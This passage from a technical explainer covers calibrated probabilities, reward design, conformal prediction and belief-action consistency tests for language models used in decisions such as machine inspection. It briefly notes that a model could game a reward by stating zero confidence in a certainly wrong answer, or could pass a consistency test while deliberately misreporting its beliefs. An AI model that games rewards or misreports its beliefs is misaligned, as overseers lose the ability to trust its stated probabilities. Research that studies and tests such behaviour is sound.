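Some other penalties fail, even though they look just as sensible. For example, the absolute difference $|q-y|$ has an expected value of $p + (1-2p)q$. If the chance of a fault is 20%, this equals $0.2 + 0.6q$, which is lowest at $q = 0$. A model trained on this penalty would state a zero chance of a fault, so the stated probabilities would collapse just as the draws did.

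Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, build on a reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Without the first term, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. With both terms, a model whose stated confidence matches its chance $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so likelier answers earn more. For a typical machine, "sound" earns 0.64 and "fault" 0.04. This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a certainly wrong answer.

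A model trained on this reward can still answer "sound" in every draw, but each reply now includes a confidence of 80%, which the operator can use.

Puri and colleagues extend the reward to replies with $K$ different answers. In their method, Multi-Answer RL, the model lists its candidates after a single stretch of reasoning and earns a point for each correct one. In the version with confidences, the reward is

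$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

where $q_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is correct. They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks: listing plausible diagnoses from symptoms, answering questions after the researchers had removed some of the necessary text, and writing short programs.

Training a model to give several answers increased diversity. The version trained to give three diagnoses per reply, without confidences, produced about eight different diagnoses in ten replies on average, while a model trained to give one diagnosis produced about four in thirty replies. The three-diagnosis version also used 56% as many tokens for the same number of diagnoses, but its first diagnosis was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model.

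The researchers measured calibration separately. The table gives the expected calibration error of the top answer.

| Training | Diagnoses | Questions with missing text | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, correctness only | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, with Brier penalty | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, correctness only | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with Brier penalty | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

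Adding the penalty improved calibration in every comparison, but asking for more answers did not. On the questions with missing text, the three-answer model with the penalty had more than twice the calibration error of its single-answer counterpart, although its answers were more varied. The three-answer model's confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the right answer was among the three for fewer than 30% of the questions. A model diagnosing a machine in the same way might assign 0.4 to a worn bearing, 0.3 to a leaking seal and 0.3 to a loose mount, leaving no probability for the machine being sound.

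Rewards can also come from the spread of a model's own draws. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to each question and calculated an entropy from the similarity of their embeddings. Using questions with known answers, they applied Platt scaling to turn this entropy into a probability $u_{\text{cal}}$ that the model's answer is wrong. They then trained the model to state that probability, $u$, after seeing the question and one answer, with the reward

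$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\ |u - u_{\text{cal}}|)$$

The absolute difference is harmless here because the target is a probability rather than a single outcome of 0 or 1. After training, the model can estimate in one reply what previously took many draws.

On trivia questions, the expected calibration error fell from 0.420 to 0.072, compared with 0.157 for a model trained with a Brier reward. On GSM8K, which wasn't part of the training, it fell from 0.322 to 0.032, compared with 0.333 with the Brier reward. Both rewards taught the model about equally well to rank right answers above wrong ones. The researchers didn't measure diversity here, and they tested only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

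This approach depends on draws that vary. If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, the entropy is always zero, and Platt scaling turns it into the same probability for every question. The trained model also estimates only the chance that its answer is wrong. That is enough to decide whether to stop a machine if the only possible answers are "sound" and "faulty", but not if different faults, such as a worn bearing and a leaking seal, lead to different losses.

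### Models that return a probability for each option

An operator can also replace the language model with one designed for such decisions. A typed decision model takes a description of the situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing text. It scores each option and applies softmax to those scores alone, so the probabilities add up to 1. The operator could describe a machine, list "faulty" and "sound" as the options, and compare the probability of "faulty" with the threshold of 0.1.

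This resembles reading the probabilities of option letters from an ordinary model, but developers train typed decision models specifically for this output. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an independent audit, describes two of them. Jev, from TypeSafe, is available only as an online service. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but it hasn't published the reward, data or architecture, so outsiders can only test the results. Laya has downloadable weights, and its code shows a training reward based on strictly proper scoring rules.

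Zhu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Lab and partner universities trained their model, Intern-Decision, with ordinary log loss on the correct option and then applied temperature scaling. The fitted temperature for the four-billion-parameter version was 1.99, which means its raw probabilities were overconfident on the fitting data.

To test Intern-Decision, its developers wrote 96 cases for which a program could calculate the exact probabilities. They include dice, lotteries, screening for defects and probability puzzles. There are only 48 different settings, since each appears with the options in two orders. Lower values are better in both columns:

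| Model | Expected Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.595 | 0.130 |
| Intern-Decision before scaling | 0.628 | 0.213 |
| Intern-Decision after scaling | 0.550 | 0.089 |

The Brier scores look poor because this version adds the errors over all options and the outcomes are random. Even a perfect forecast for a fair die would score 5/6. Scaling improved both measures in all six categories of cases. The comparison with Jev is a claim by the makers of a competing model, who wrote the cases and fitted a temperature for their own model but used Jev as supplied.

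A temperature can improve forecasts on average but make an individual forecast worse, as one of the cases shows. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a player picks the first. A host who knows where the prize is then opens another door that has no prize. The player's door still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize, so the remaining door has a 2/3 chance. Intern-Decision originally gave the remaining door a probability of 0.651, or odds of 1.87 to 1. Scaling changed the odds to $1.87^{1/1.99} = 1.37$, or a probability of 0.578. The original forecast was slightly too cautious, and the temperature made it more so because it was fitted to a model that was usually overconfident. If the right decision is to act whenever the probability exceeds 0.6, the scaled forecast would lead to the wrong one. Jev overestimated the probability, at 0.82.

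An outside test found that Jev's probabilities depend on the format of the question. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) used 365 questions based on 92 problems, each about a statement with an exactly known probability. Jev's average error was 8 percentage points when it gave the probability that the statement was true in its yes/no format, and 24 points when it chose between the options "True" and "False", even though the correct probability is the same in both formats.

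Porcedda suggests that in the second format Jev leaves out a hidden share for "uncertain" and rescales the other two. A correction based on this idea cut the average error to 12 points. Porcedda fitted the correction to the benchmark itself, so a user would have to check it on new cases. The fit also doesn't prove that Jev works this way internally.

The correction can reverse a decision. In Porcedda's example, Jev gives a statement a probability of 0.632, and wrongly treating it as true or as false brings a loss of 100. The expected loss is 36.8 for treating it as true and 63.2 for treating it as false. The correction lowers the probability to 0.400, which changes the expected losses to 60 and 40, so treating the statement as false becomes the better choice. Referring the case to a person, at a loss of 45, isn't the best choice with either probability. In the inspection example, the operator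 should use the yes/no format, but an average error of 8 points would still be large compared with a threshold of 10%.

Software might decide a case by itself only when the model's top probability passes a threshold, set so that 95% of these automatic decisions are right. In Brom's audit of Jev and Laya, thresholds chosen because they reached the target accuracy on a sample of past cases missed it in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the new cases came from the same source as the sample. A threshold can reach 95% on a sample by luck, and searching through many thresholds makes this more likely. A stricter method called Learn then Test accepts a threshold only if the evidence leaves a statistical margin, and its thresholds met the target in all 190 evaluations.

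The guarantee often failed when the cases changed. Brom set a threshold for Jev on requests in English and applied it to the same kind of requests in other languages and regions. The 95% guarantee held in only 8 of 51. Guarantees based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors. Learn then Test does not protect against such changes, because its guarantee applies only when new cases resemble the old ones.

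Other independent tests of Jev disagree, according to Brom's review. Deußer and colleagues found it well calibrated on 37 datasets. Sharma and colleagues found it underconfident and sensitive to wording on an artificial benchmark, so much so that, with unequal losses, using its probabilities could be worse than using only its top answer. All these tests measure calibration or accuracy, not diversity, which isn't a useful measure for a model that returns the whole distribution at once.

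A typed decision model may distinguish between machines for which an ordinary model's draws all agree, but the operator still needs records to check whether it does. These records should describe machines in the same language and format as future cases, and some should be set aside for testing. Training such a model on the operator's own machines would take more data. In Brom's tests in four further domains, a fine-tuned Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples to match Jev, and in one domain it never did. An operator with a hundred records could fit a temperature but would probably have too few to train a model.

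## Computing the decision from the samples

An operator can turn a set of samples into a decision with a few lines of code if records show that the share of samples giving each answer is calibrated, or if the operator has corrected those shares.

### Averaging losses over draws

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ replies and assign each to a state, such as "sound" or "fault".
2. For every action, look up the loss in each drawn state.
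3. Average these losses for each action.
4. Choose the action with the lowest average.

In symbols, with $s_i$ for the state in draw $i$,

$$\hat L(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(a, s_i), \qquad \hat a = \arg\min_a \hat L(a)$$

Suppose 20 of 100 draws answer "fault". Running the machine loses 100 in those 20 draws and nothing in the other 80, an average of 20. Stopping it loses 10 in every draw, so the operator stops it. If the operator has recalibrated the share of draws giving each answer, they weight the losses by the corrected probabilities instead of weighting every draw equally by $1/N$.

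Operations researchers call this method sample average approximation, and it also works when the action is a quantity. *LLM-SAA* (2026) applies model-generated distributions to choosing product ranges, prices and stock levels. For stock levels, the model estimates the mean and standard deviation of an item's weekly demand. If these are 100 and 20, and a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold item, the best order is about 126, the quantity with a 90% chance of covering demand, rather than the most likely demand of 100.

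The draws should describe the machine's condition, not recommend an action. A model that answers "Should I stop this machine?" must itself combine a forecast with the losses, and it may do so badly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that when models were asked directly for decisions, between a quarter and a half of those decisions contradicted the models' stated beliefs. *Position* (2026), which argues for Bayesian control of AI agents, and *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) both recommend a decision layer outside the model.

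### What a majority vote leaves out

The table compares three rules for machines that are faulty 20% of the time, when the model gives "fault" a probability of 20%.

| Rule | Share of machines stopped | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the lowest expected loss | 100% | 10 |
| Act on a single draw | 20% | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18 |
| Follow the majority of draws | 0% | 20 |

Acting on a single draw for each machine stops a random fifth of the machines rather than the fifth that are faulty, because the draw adds no information about the machine. Aziz and Eikema describe sampling as a way to explore a model's distribution, not to choose the best output.

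Majority voting, often called self-consistency, is popular for maths problems and trivia. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, prove that the most common answer is the best choice if a right answer has zero loss and all wrong answers have the same loss. If the loss from a wrong answer is 1, the expected loss is $1 - \max_a P(a)$. The losses in the inspection example are far from equal. A vote of 99 to 1 for "sound" leads to the same action as a vote of 51 to 49, although running has an expected loss of 1 in the first case and 49 in the second. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) shows that a majority vote among several advisers is also generally not the best guide when losses are unequal, or when some advisers are more reliable than others.

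The two rules also need different numbers of draws. With a fixed budget, a program taking a vote can stop sampling as soon as the remaining draws can't change the winner. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) works out how much sampling this saves. If the first six of ten draws are "sound", the vote is settled, but the operator's decision is still open because two "fault" answers among the last four would raise the "fault" share to 20%.

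### How many draws are enough

Suppose the operator stops a machine whenever at least 10% of the draws are "fault". If the model correctly gives a fault a 20% probability, the only possible mistake is to run the machine because fewer than 10% of the draws happened to be "fault".

| Draws | Chance of running the machine | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 18.0 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 11.1 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 10.2 |
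| 100 | 0.2% | 10.0 |

Fifty draws are plenty here. When the probability is closer to the threshold, the operator needs more draws to tell which side it is on, but a wrong choice adds less to the expected loss. Reliably distinguishing a fault probability of 12% from 10% takes about a thousand draws, yet running the machine by mistake at 12% raises the expected loss only from 10 to 12.

Rare outcomes with large losses are harder to estimate from samples. Suppose the only risk of running a machine is a 1% chance of a fire, with a loss of 5,000. The expected loss from running is 50 and the loss from stopping is 10, so the operator should stop the machine. But there is a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance that a hundred draws contain no fire, in which case the operator estimates the loss from running as zero and runs the machine. This raises the average loss from 10 to about 25. It takes 299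 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% outcome at least once, and about 3,000 for a 0.1% outcome.

Small samples can also exaggerate a rare outcome. If the chance of a fire were 0.1%, running the machine would lose only 5 on average and would be the better action. But about one in ten samples of 100 draws would still include a fire, which would raise the estimated loss to at least 50 and lead the operator to stop the machine.

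Reading token probabilities avoids this sampling noise where the model's provider allows it. The operator can also split the question in two. If 20% of machines have a fault and 5% of faults start a fire, the operator can first ask whether the machine has a fault, then ask in a second prompt whether a machine with a fault will start a fire. A hundred samples miss a 5% outcome only 0.6% of the time. Multiplying the two shares gives the 1% chance of a fire, but both answers have to be calibrated.

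Increasing the number of draws $N$ reduces the noise that sampling adds to the Brier score, but it doesn't reduce the gap between the model's probability and the correct one. The accuracy of majority voting also approaches a fixed limit as $N$ grows, which *Best-of-∞* (2025) studies. If the model gives "fault" 5% when the true rate is 20%, extra draws even increase the average loss. With ten draws, sampling noise leads the operator to stop 40% of the machines, and the average loss is 16. With a hundred, the operator stops only 3% of them, and the average loss rises to 19.7.

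### DeLLMa, an early full procedure

In the inspection example, the states and losses are known in advance. In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had a language model supply them too. In their main example, a farmer wants to choose the most profitable fruit to plant, given a government market report and last year's prices and yields.

The model first lists factors that could affect the result, such as the weather, and a few possible values for each. A state is one combination of values. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049 states, too many to consider one by one. The model therefore rates each value separately on a verbal scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the ratings to numbers, rescales them to add up to 1 and draws states from the resulting probabilities.

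The program treats the factors as independent, which can hide joint risks. If drought and high water prices each have a probability of 20% and always occur together, the probability of both is 20%, but the program calculates 4%.

To obtain utilities, the program pairs each fruit with the same sample of states and has the model rank small batches of these pairs by how well they serve the farmer's goal. It then fits a score $u$ to each pair with the Bradley–Terry model:

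$$\Pr(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}$$

Finally, the program averages each fruit's scores over the sampled states and picks the fruit with the highest average. This step is limited because a ranking doesn't show how much better or worse one outcome is than another. For example, "running a faulty machine" comes last whether the loss is 100 or 10,000. An operator who knows the losses should enter them directly.

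With an early version of GPT-4, the best variant chose the most profitable fruit in 73.3% of 120 problems, compared with 33.3% for OpenAI's o1-preview when asked directly. When choosing a stock to hold for a month, they scored 64.2% and 35.0%. Taking the majority of several direct answers was also much less accurate than the best variant.

These results are weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of problems. The 120 farming problems all use the same seven fruits in a single year, with one problem for each combination of two or more fruits. A method that only recognised the most profitable of the seven would be right in at least 63 of them, or 52.5%. The stock problems all concern December 2023. Scoring by the action that turned out best also rewards luck, since a sound decision under uncertainty can turn out badly.

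When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's forecast probabilities with equal ones for all values, accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. Claude 3's accuracy fell further, from 40.8% to 32.5%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model compare specific scenarios, not from the probabilities it gives them. *PlanU* (2025) points out another limit, that DeLLMa doesn't use feedback from the results of its decisions. The operator can get this feedback from past machines.

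### When the action is itself a text

A translator or report writer has to choose a text, and the possible actions are then as numerous as the texts themselves. Minimum Bayes risk decoding handles this by using the draws twice, as candidates and as possible right answers. For each candidate $y_i$, a program calculates the average utility

$$\hat u(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

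and returns the candidate with the highest one. The utility $u$ is usually a measure of how similar two texts are.

Aziz and Eikema illustrate the method with five draws for the Dutch sentence "Het is mooi weer vandaag". Four are translations such as "The weather is nice today", and one is empty. One of the translations has similarities of about 0.9 to the other three and −0.10 to the empty text, so its average is about 0.65. The empty text resembles none of the others, so the method can't choose it, even when it is the most probable single text. The drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of draws.

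Similarity is a poor utility when some mistakes are worse than others. If 80 of 100 draft reports describe a machine as sound and 20 describe a fault, a "sound" report will be the most similar to the rest. The method will therefore choose it, as a majority vote would, even if missing a fault is much worse than a false alarm. The utility has to include the consequences of acting on the report.

Tomov and colleagues convert each draw into a simpler object, such as a set of answers, and then compute the best object directly, even if no draw contained it. If leaving out a right item and including a wrong one incur the same loss, the best set contains every item that appears in at least half the draws. If one of three draws names the Pacific, another the Atlantic and the third the Indian Ocean, no item reaches half, so the best set is empty, which amounts to declining to answer.

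On questions with several right answers, this reduced the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3's average number of wrong or missing items from 0.674 with beam search to 0.601. It made almost no difference on questions with one right answer. The gains were largest where the 20 draws varied most, so a collapsed model would benefit little.

The same calculation provides a measure of uncertainty. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, define it as the lowest expected loss that any available action can achieve:

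$$R(x) = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}[\ell(a,s)]$$

For a numerical estimate with squared error, this is the variance. In the inspection example it is $\min(10, 100p)$, which is 5 at a fault probability of 5% and 10 at 20%. Unlike entropy, it ignores variation that doesn't affect the user, such as which supporting facts a reply mentions.

Computing the decision from samples also provides a calibration test for long replies. A researcher groups questions by the loss predicted from the model's samples, then checks whether the replies incur that loss. Wang and Holmes found that instruction tuning harmed the calibration of Llama 3.1 70B much less by this test than an earlier study of token probabilities had suggested. The exception was TruthfulQA. Liu's *The Alignment Tax* measured collapse on that dataset, so the collapse it found needn't mean that calibration is equally poor on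 other questions.

### Decisions without a single right state

In some tasks, even experts disagree about the state. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) studies replies to pupils who made a maths mistake, where teachers may reasonably choose different strategies. A tutoring model generated 32 sample replies, a second model estimated the probability of each strategy, and a third rated how well each reply suited each strategy. One rule chose the reply with the highest expected rating. A more cautious rule listed the plausible strategies and chose the reply whose lowest rating across those strategies was highest.

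Replies chosen by the expected-utility rule received an average score of 0.892 from a separate evaluation model, compared with 0.858 for ordinary sampling and 0.809 for the worst-case rule. The plausible strategies often included poor ones, such as making generic remarks or telling the pupil the solution, and the worst-case rule favoured replies that suited them. Under a worst-case rule, the operator would stop every machine for which a fault was on the list, whatever the fault's probability.

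When the task was to write reviews of scientific papers, both rules usually improved on sampling, and the expected-utility rule generally did better. The forecasts of review scores were right only about a third of the time, but replacing them with much more accurate forecasts based on human reviews made no significant difference to the reviews. Like the test with equal probabilities in DeLLMa, this doesn't show how much improving the probabilities would help. The reviews came from open models from 2025 with at most 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

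### Declining to answer or asking a person

Declining to answer is also an action, and its loss depends on what happens next. If the machine keeps running when a program declines to forecast, declining has the same expected loss as choosing to run the machine. If the machine is paused, the loss comes from the delay.

Asking a person adds another row to the loss table. Suppose an engineer can carry out the conclusive test from the earlier example, again at a cost of 3. The operator then stops only faulty machines, so the expected losses are

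$$L(\text{run}) = 100p, \qquad L(\text{stop}) = 10, \qquad L(\text{ask}) = 3 + 10p$$

Calling the engineer is better than running when $p$ exceeds 3/90, or 3.3%, and better than stopping when $p$ is below 70%. The operator should therefore call when $p$ is between 3.3% and 70%.

If the engineer overlooks one fault in ten, the expected loss of asking rises to $3 + p(0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 100) = 3 + 19p$. Asking is now the best action only when $p$ is between 3.7% and 37%. At a fault probability of 50%, the best action is to stop the machine without asking, even though uncertainty about its condition is greatest there.

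When every wrong answer has the same loss, the rule reduces to a confidence threshold below which the program should ask for help. A program that overstates its confidence will therefore ask too seldom. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a threshold of $1 - c/L$, where $c$ is the loss from asking and $L$ the loss from a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for an adviser who is right with probability $q$, which changes the threshold for a finished answer to $q - c/L$. If $c = 4$ and $L = 100$, the program should ask a perfect adviser when its confidence is below 96%, and an adviser who is right 95% of the time only when it is below 91%.

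According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's plus the cost of asking, so the most uncertain cases aren't always the ones to pass on. An experiment by Wang and Holmes supports this. They had models translate English into Kurdish and Tamil with four examples in the prompt, and could send some sentences to a costlier version with 128 examples. For two GPT models, choosing the sentences where more examples could most reduce expected loss was consistently better than choosing at random, while choosing those with the highest total expected loss was sometimes no better than random.

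### Setting thresholds from past cases

These thresholds assume calibrated probabilities. Conformal prediction does without that assumption by using past cases to decide which answers to keep on a list. In its usual form, split conformal prediction, the operator gives each past machine a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true condition. For a list that contains the truth at least 95% of the time, the operator sorts the scores of, say, 99 machines and takes the 95th smallest, $\tau$. The list for a new machine is

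$$C(x) = \{s : 1 - P(s \mid x) \le \tau\}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.93, the list contains every state with a probability of at least 7%. If a machine has a fault probability of 3%, the list contains only "sound" and the machine can run. If the fault probability is 8%, the list contains both states, and the operator can stop the machine or call the engineer.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new machine's score is equally likely to take any rank when it is ranked with the 99 old ones. The new score is therefore among the 95 smallest at least 95% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor.

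That 95% is an average over all machines and doesn't account for losses. If 20 of 100 machines are faulty, the five permitted misses could all be faulty machines, a quarter of the 20. Running those five would lose 500. If only 2% of machines were faulty, lists that never included a fault would contain the correct answer 98% of the time.

The error rate among machines that the operator runs or stops without help can also exceed 5%. A list with both states can't be wrong, so every miss occurs on a machine with a shorter list. If 60 of 100 machines have one-state lists and five of those lists are wrong, the error rate among them is 8.3%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control this rate instead, as does the Learn then Test method in Brom's audit.

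The guarantee can hold even when the lists are useless. If a collapsed model gives "fault" zero probability and 20% of the past machines were faulty, a fifth of the scores equal 1, so the 95th smallest is also 1 and every list contains both states. With open questions, the list can only contain answers that were drawn. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that the coverage target can't exceed the share of past cases in which the right answer was drawn. If it was drawn for 85% of past machines, no threshold can reach 95% coverage.

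Standard conformal prediction also assumes one true answer per case. For papers with several human review scores, Daheim and Gurevych used a variant that lowers the theoretical guarantee from 95% to 90%. For tutoring, they had only one label per case, and the lists contained 77% of all strategies on average, which narrows the choice very little.

The guarantee can fail when new cases differ from the old ones (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, 2026). In a study of drug-like molecules, *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026), conformal guarantees were useful only when the past cases resembled the molecules being screened. Changing the model's settings after calibration can also affect the guarantee, and *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time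 Model Shift* (2026) examines which guarantees survive such changes. An operator who changes the model, the prompt or the temperature should therefore recompute the scores of the past machines and set a new threshold.

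## Checking that a model's own decisions follow its probabilities

An operator who computes a decision outside the model can be sure that the decision follows from the probabilities. Many users instead let the model read the vibration data and then stop the machine or leave it running. Calibrated probabilities help these users only if the model's actions depend on them. Suppose a model correctly gives a machine a 20% chance of a fault when asked, but lets it run even though the prompt lists the inspection losses. The model may have misapplied the losses, or the 20% may have had little to do with its choice, and a calibration test would not reveal either problem.

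Researchers in this area use "belief" to mean the probability that accounts for an agent's behaviour, which may differ from the probability the agent states.

### Testing whether actions carry extra information

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing which losses a model applies. They present the same evidence in two separate conversations, asking for a probability in one and an action in the other. If the stated probability is the belief behind the action, the action should be unrelated to the true state among cases with the same stated probability.

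In an invented example, two models each give the same 100 machines a 20% chance of a fault, and 20 of the machines are faulty.

| Model | Action | Machines | Faulty | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| A | Run | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| B | Stop | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| B | Run | 50 | 2 | 4% |

Both models are calibrated on these machines. Model A passes the test because its action gives no further information about whether a machine is faulty. Model B fails because the machines it stops are faulty nine times as often as those it runs, so its actions must draw on evidence that is not reflected in its 20% estimate.

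A model can fail the test and still make good decisions. Model B loses an average of 7 per machine and Model A loses 15. An operator who acted on the stated 20% would stop every machine and lose 10 on each. The operator would do better to copy Model B's actions than to calculate a decision from its stated probability.

The test allows for agents that make mistakes or choose partly at random. Yamin and colleagues assume that an agent with belief $p$ picks its action probabilities $\lambda$ to solve

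$$q(p) = \arg\min_{\lambda}\Big[\sum_a \lambda_a\,L(a,p) + C(\lambda)\Big]$$

where $L(a,p)$ is the expected loss of action $a$ and $C$ is any strictly convex function. Different choices of $C$ produce different kinds of imperfect agent, including one that trades expected loss against departing from a default policy. The evidence affects $q$ only through $p$. Once $p$ is fixed, the action is therefore a random draw with fixed chances, and for every state $s$

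$$\Pr(a \mid p, s) = \Pr(a \mid p)$$

The proof requires that losses depend on the action and the state, but not on the evidence. Without this restriction, any behaviour would count as rational, since a model that stops noisy machines could have a preference for stopping them. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no outside observer could distinguish this preference from a belief that noisy machines are faulty, and they choose to count it as part of the belief.

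A model that ignores the evidence and acts at random also passes, so they add a second requirement. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices have to shift towards actions that are worth more when the condition is present. With only two actions, the model must stop machines with a higher stated fault probability at least as often as those with a lower one. On the cases tested, a model that meets both requirements behaves just like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated belief, but it could still be deliberately misreporting.

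### Results from medical diagnosis

The researchers applied the test to GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease and diabetes from patient records, and the causes of fever and of crying in children from probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases. Each language model was given every case five times and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

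All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the other models. The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight combinations, and it was 0.00% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help, because recalibration can't add missing evidence.

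The second condition held up better. Choices shifted clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and were compatible with the condition in six more. Only Llama on fever violated it.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that a machine has a fault. It also estimates a 40% chance if a further test finds noise and 10% if it doesn't, and rates the two results equally likely. Averaging those two estimates gives 25%, not 20%. The models' discrepancies were typically much larger than those of a statistical baseline, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this check.

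### One belief behind sixteen answers

Researchers can also treat a stated probability as one imperfect measurement of a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this approach with nine models and 500 cases in each of three fields. The models screened patients for kidney disease, identified the werewolf from transcripts of a game with hidden roles, and predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would have the higher average result. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case. One asked for a numerical probability, two for multiple-choice judgements of likelihood, and 13 for yes-or-no decisions.

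Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 to each case. For decision $j$, they assumed

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{act})}{1-\Pr(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with a positive $\beta_j$, so that a higher belief always makes action more likely. If a model's answers had nothing in common, no value of $z$ would predict them. The researchers inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance is 50%. Weaker models did much worse. Giving each case a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

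The same equation yields a model's implied decision threshold, the belief at which it is equally likely to act or not:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}}$$

If $\alpha_j$ is 2.2 and $\beta_j$ is 2, the threshold is 25%, but with the inspection losses it should be 10%. This model would run most of the machines that it gives a 20% chance of a fault, although it should inspect them.

Smolin and Wilder used these thresholds to test for framing effects, in which a model decides differently when the same problem is worded differently. In one prompt, they told the model to act if the probability was at least 10%. In another, they said a missed case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, and in a third they offered a bet that gained nine points if the event occurred and lost one point if it didn't. All three imply a threshold of 10%. The inspection losses imply the same threshold, because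 stopping a faulty machine saves 90 and stopping a sound one wastes 10.

Weaker models had different thresholds for the three wordings, often higher ones for bets. Smolin and Wilder plotted the thresholds of three models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds it was given, and the wording had little effect on its decisions. A higher threshold for bets isn't necessarily a mistake, since a risk-averse agent would also have one. But rewording a prompt could change how often a weaker model stops machines, even if the losses stay the same.

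For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. Weak models' stated probabilities captured considerably less of it. Like AUROC, this measure depends only on ranking.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also sampled five reasoning texts for the same case and then five probabilities after each text. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which reasoning text preceded them. They tested only Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, but the result complicates the independence test. If a model's belief varies between conversations, the probability it gives in one conversation is a noisy measure of the belief it acts on in another. The action can then carry extra information even if the model always acts on its belief. Rounding has the same effect. A model that outputs 15%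 whether its belief is 12% or 18% will fail the test if it stops machines more often when its belief is 18%. Some of the small failures in the medical tasks may therefore reflect imprecise reporting.

A user who wants the probability behind a particular action should ask for it after the same reasoning text that preceded the action. Even then, the action may not follow from the probability, as an experiment with a simulated maze suggests. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid as text at every step. The main analysis covers 3,194 moves.

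For this analysis, the researchers didn't ask the model for its belief. They trained classifiers, called probes, to read its position and other facts from its internal activations, and inferred the value it placed on each position from its moves. The belief–action gap is the expected value lost by making the chosen move instead of the best move under the decoded belief. In the inspection example, a model that believes a fault has a probability of 20% and runs the machine has a gap of 20 − 10 = 10. Perfect information would be worth another 8, as calculated earlier. Okcu and colleagues split the total of 18 in the same way:

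| Average per move | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the moves fitted the decoded belief better, even though the belief had become less precise. The probe identified the exact position on the grid in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

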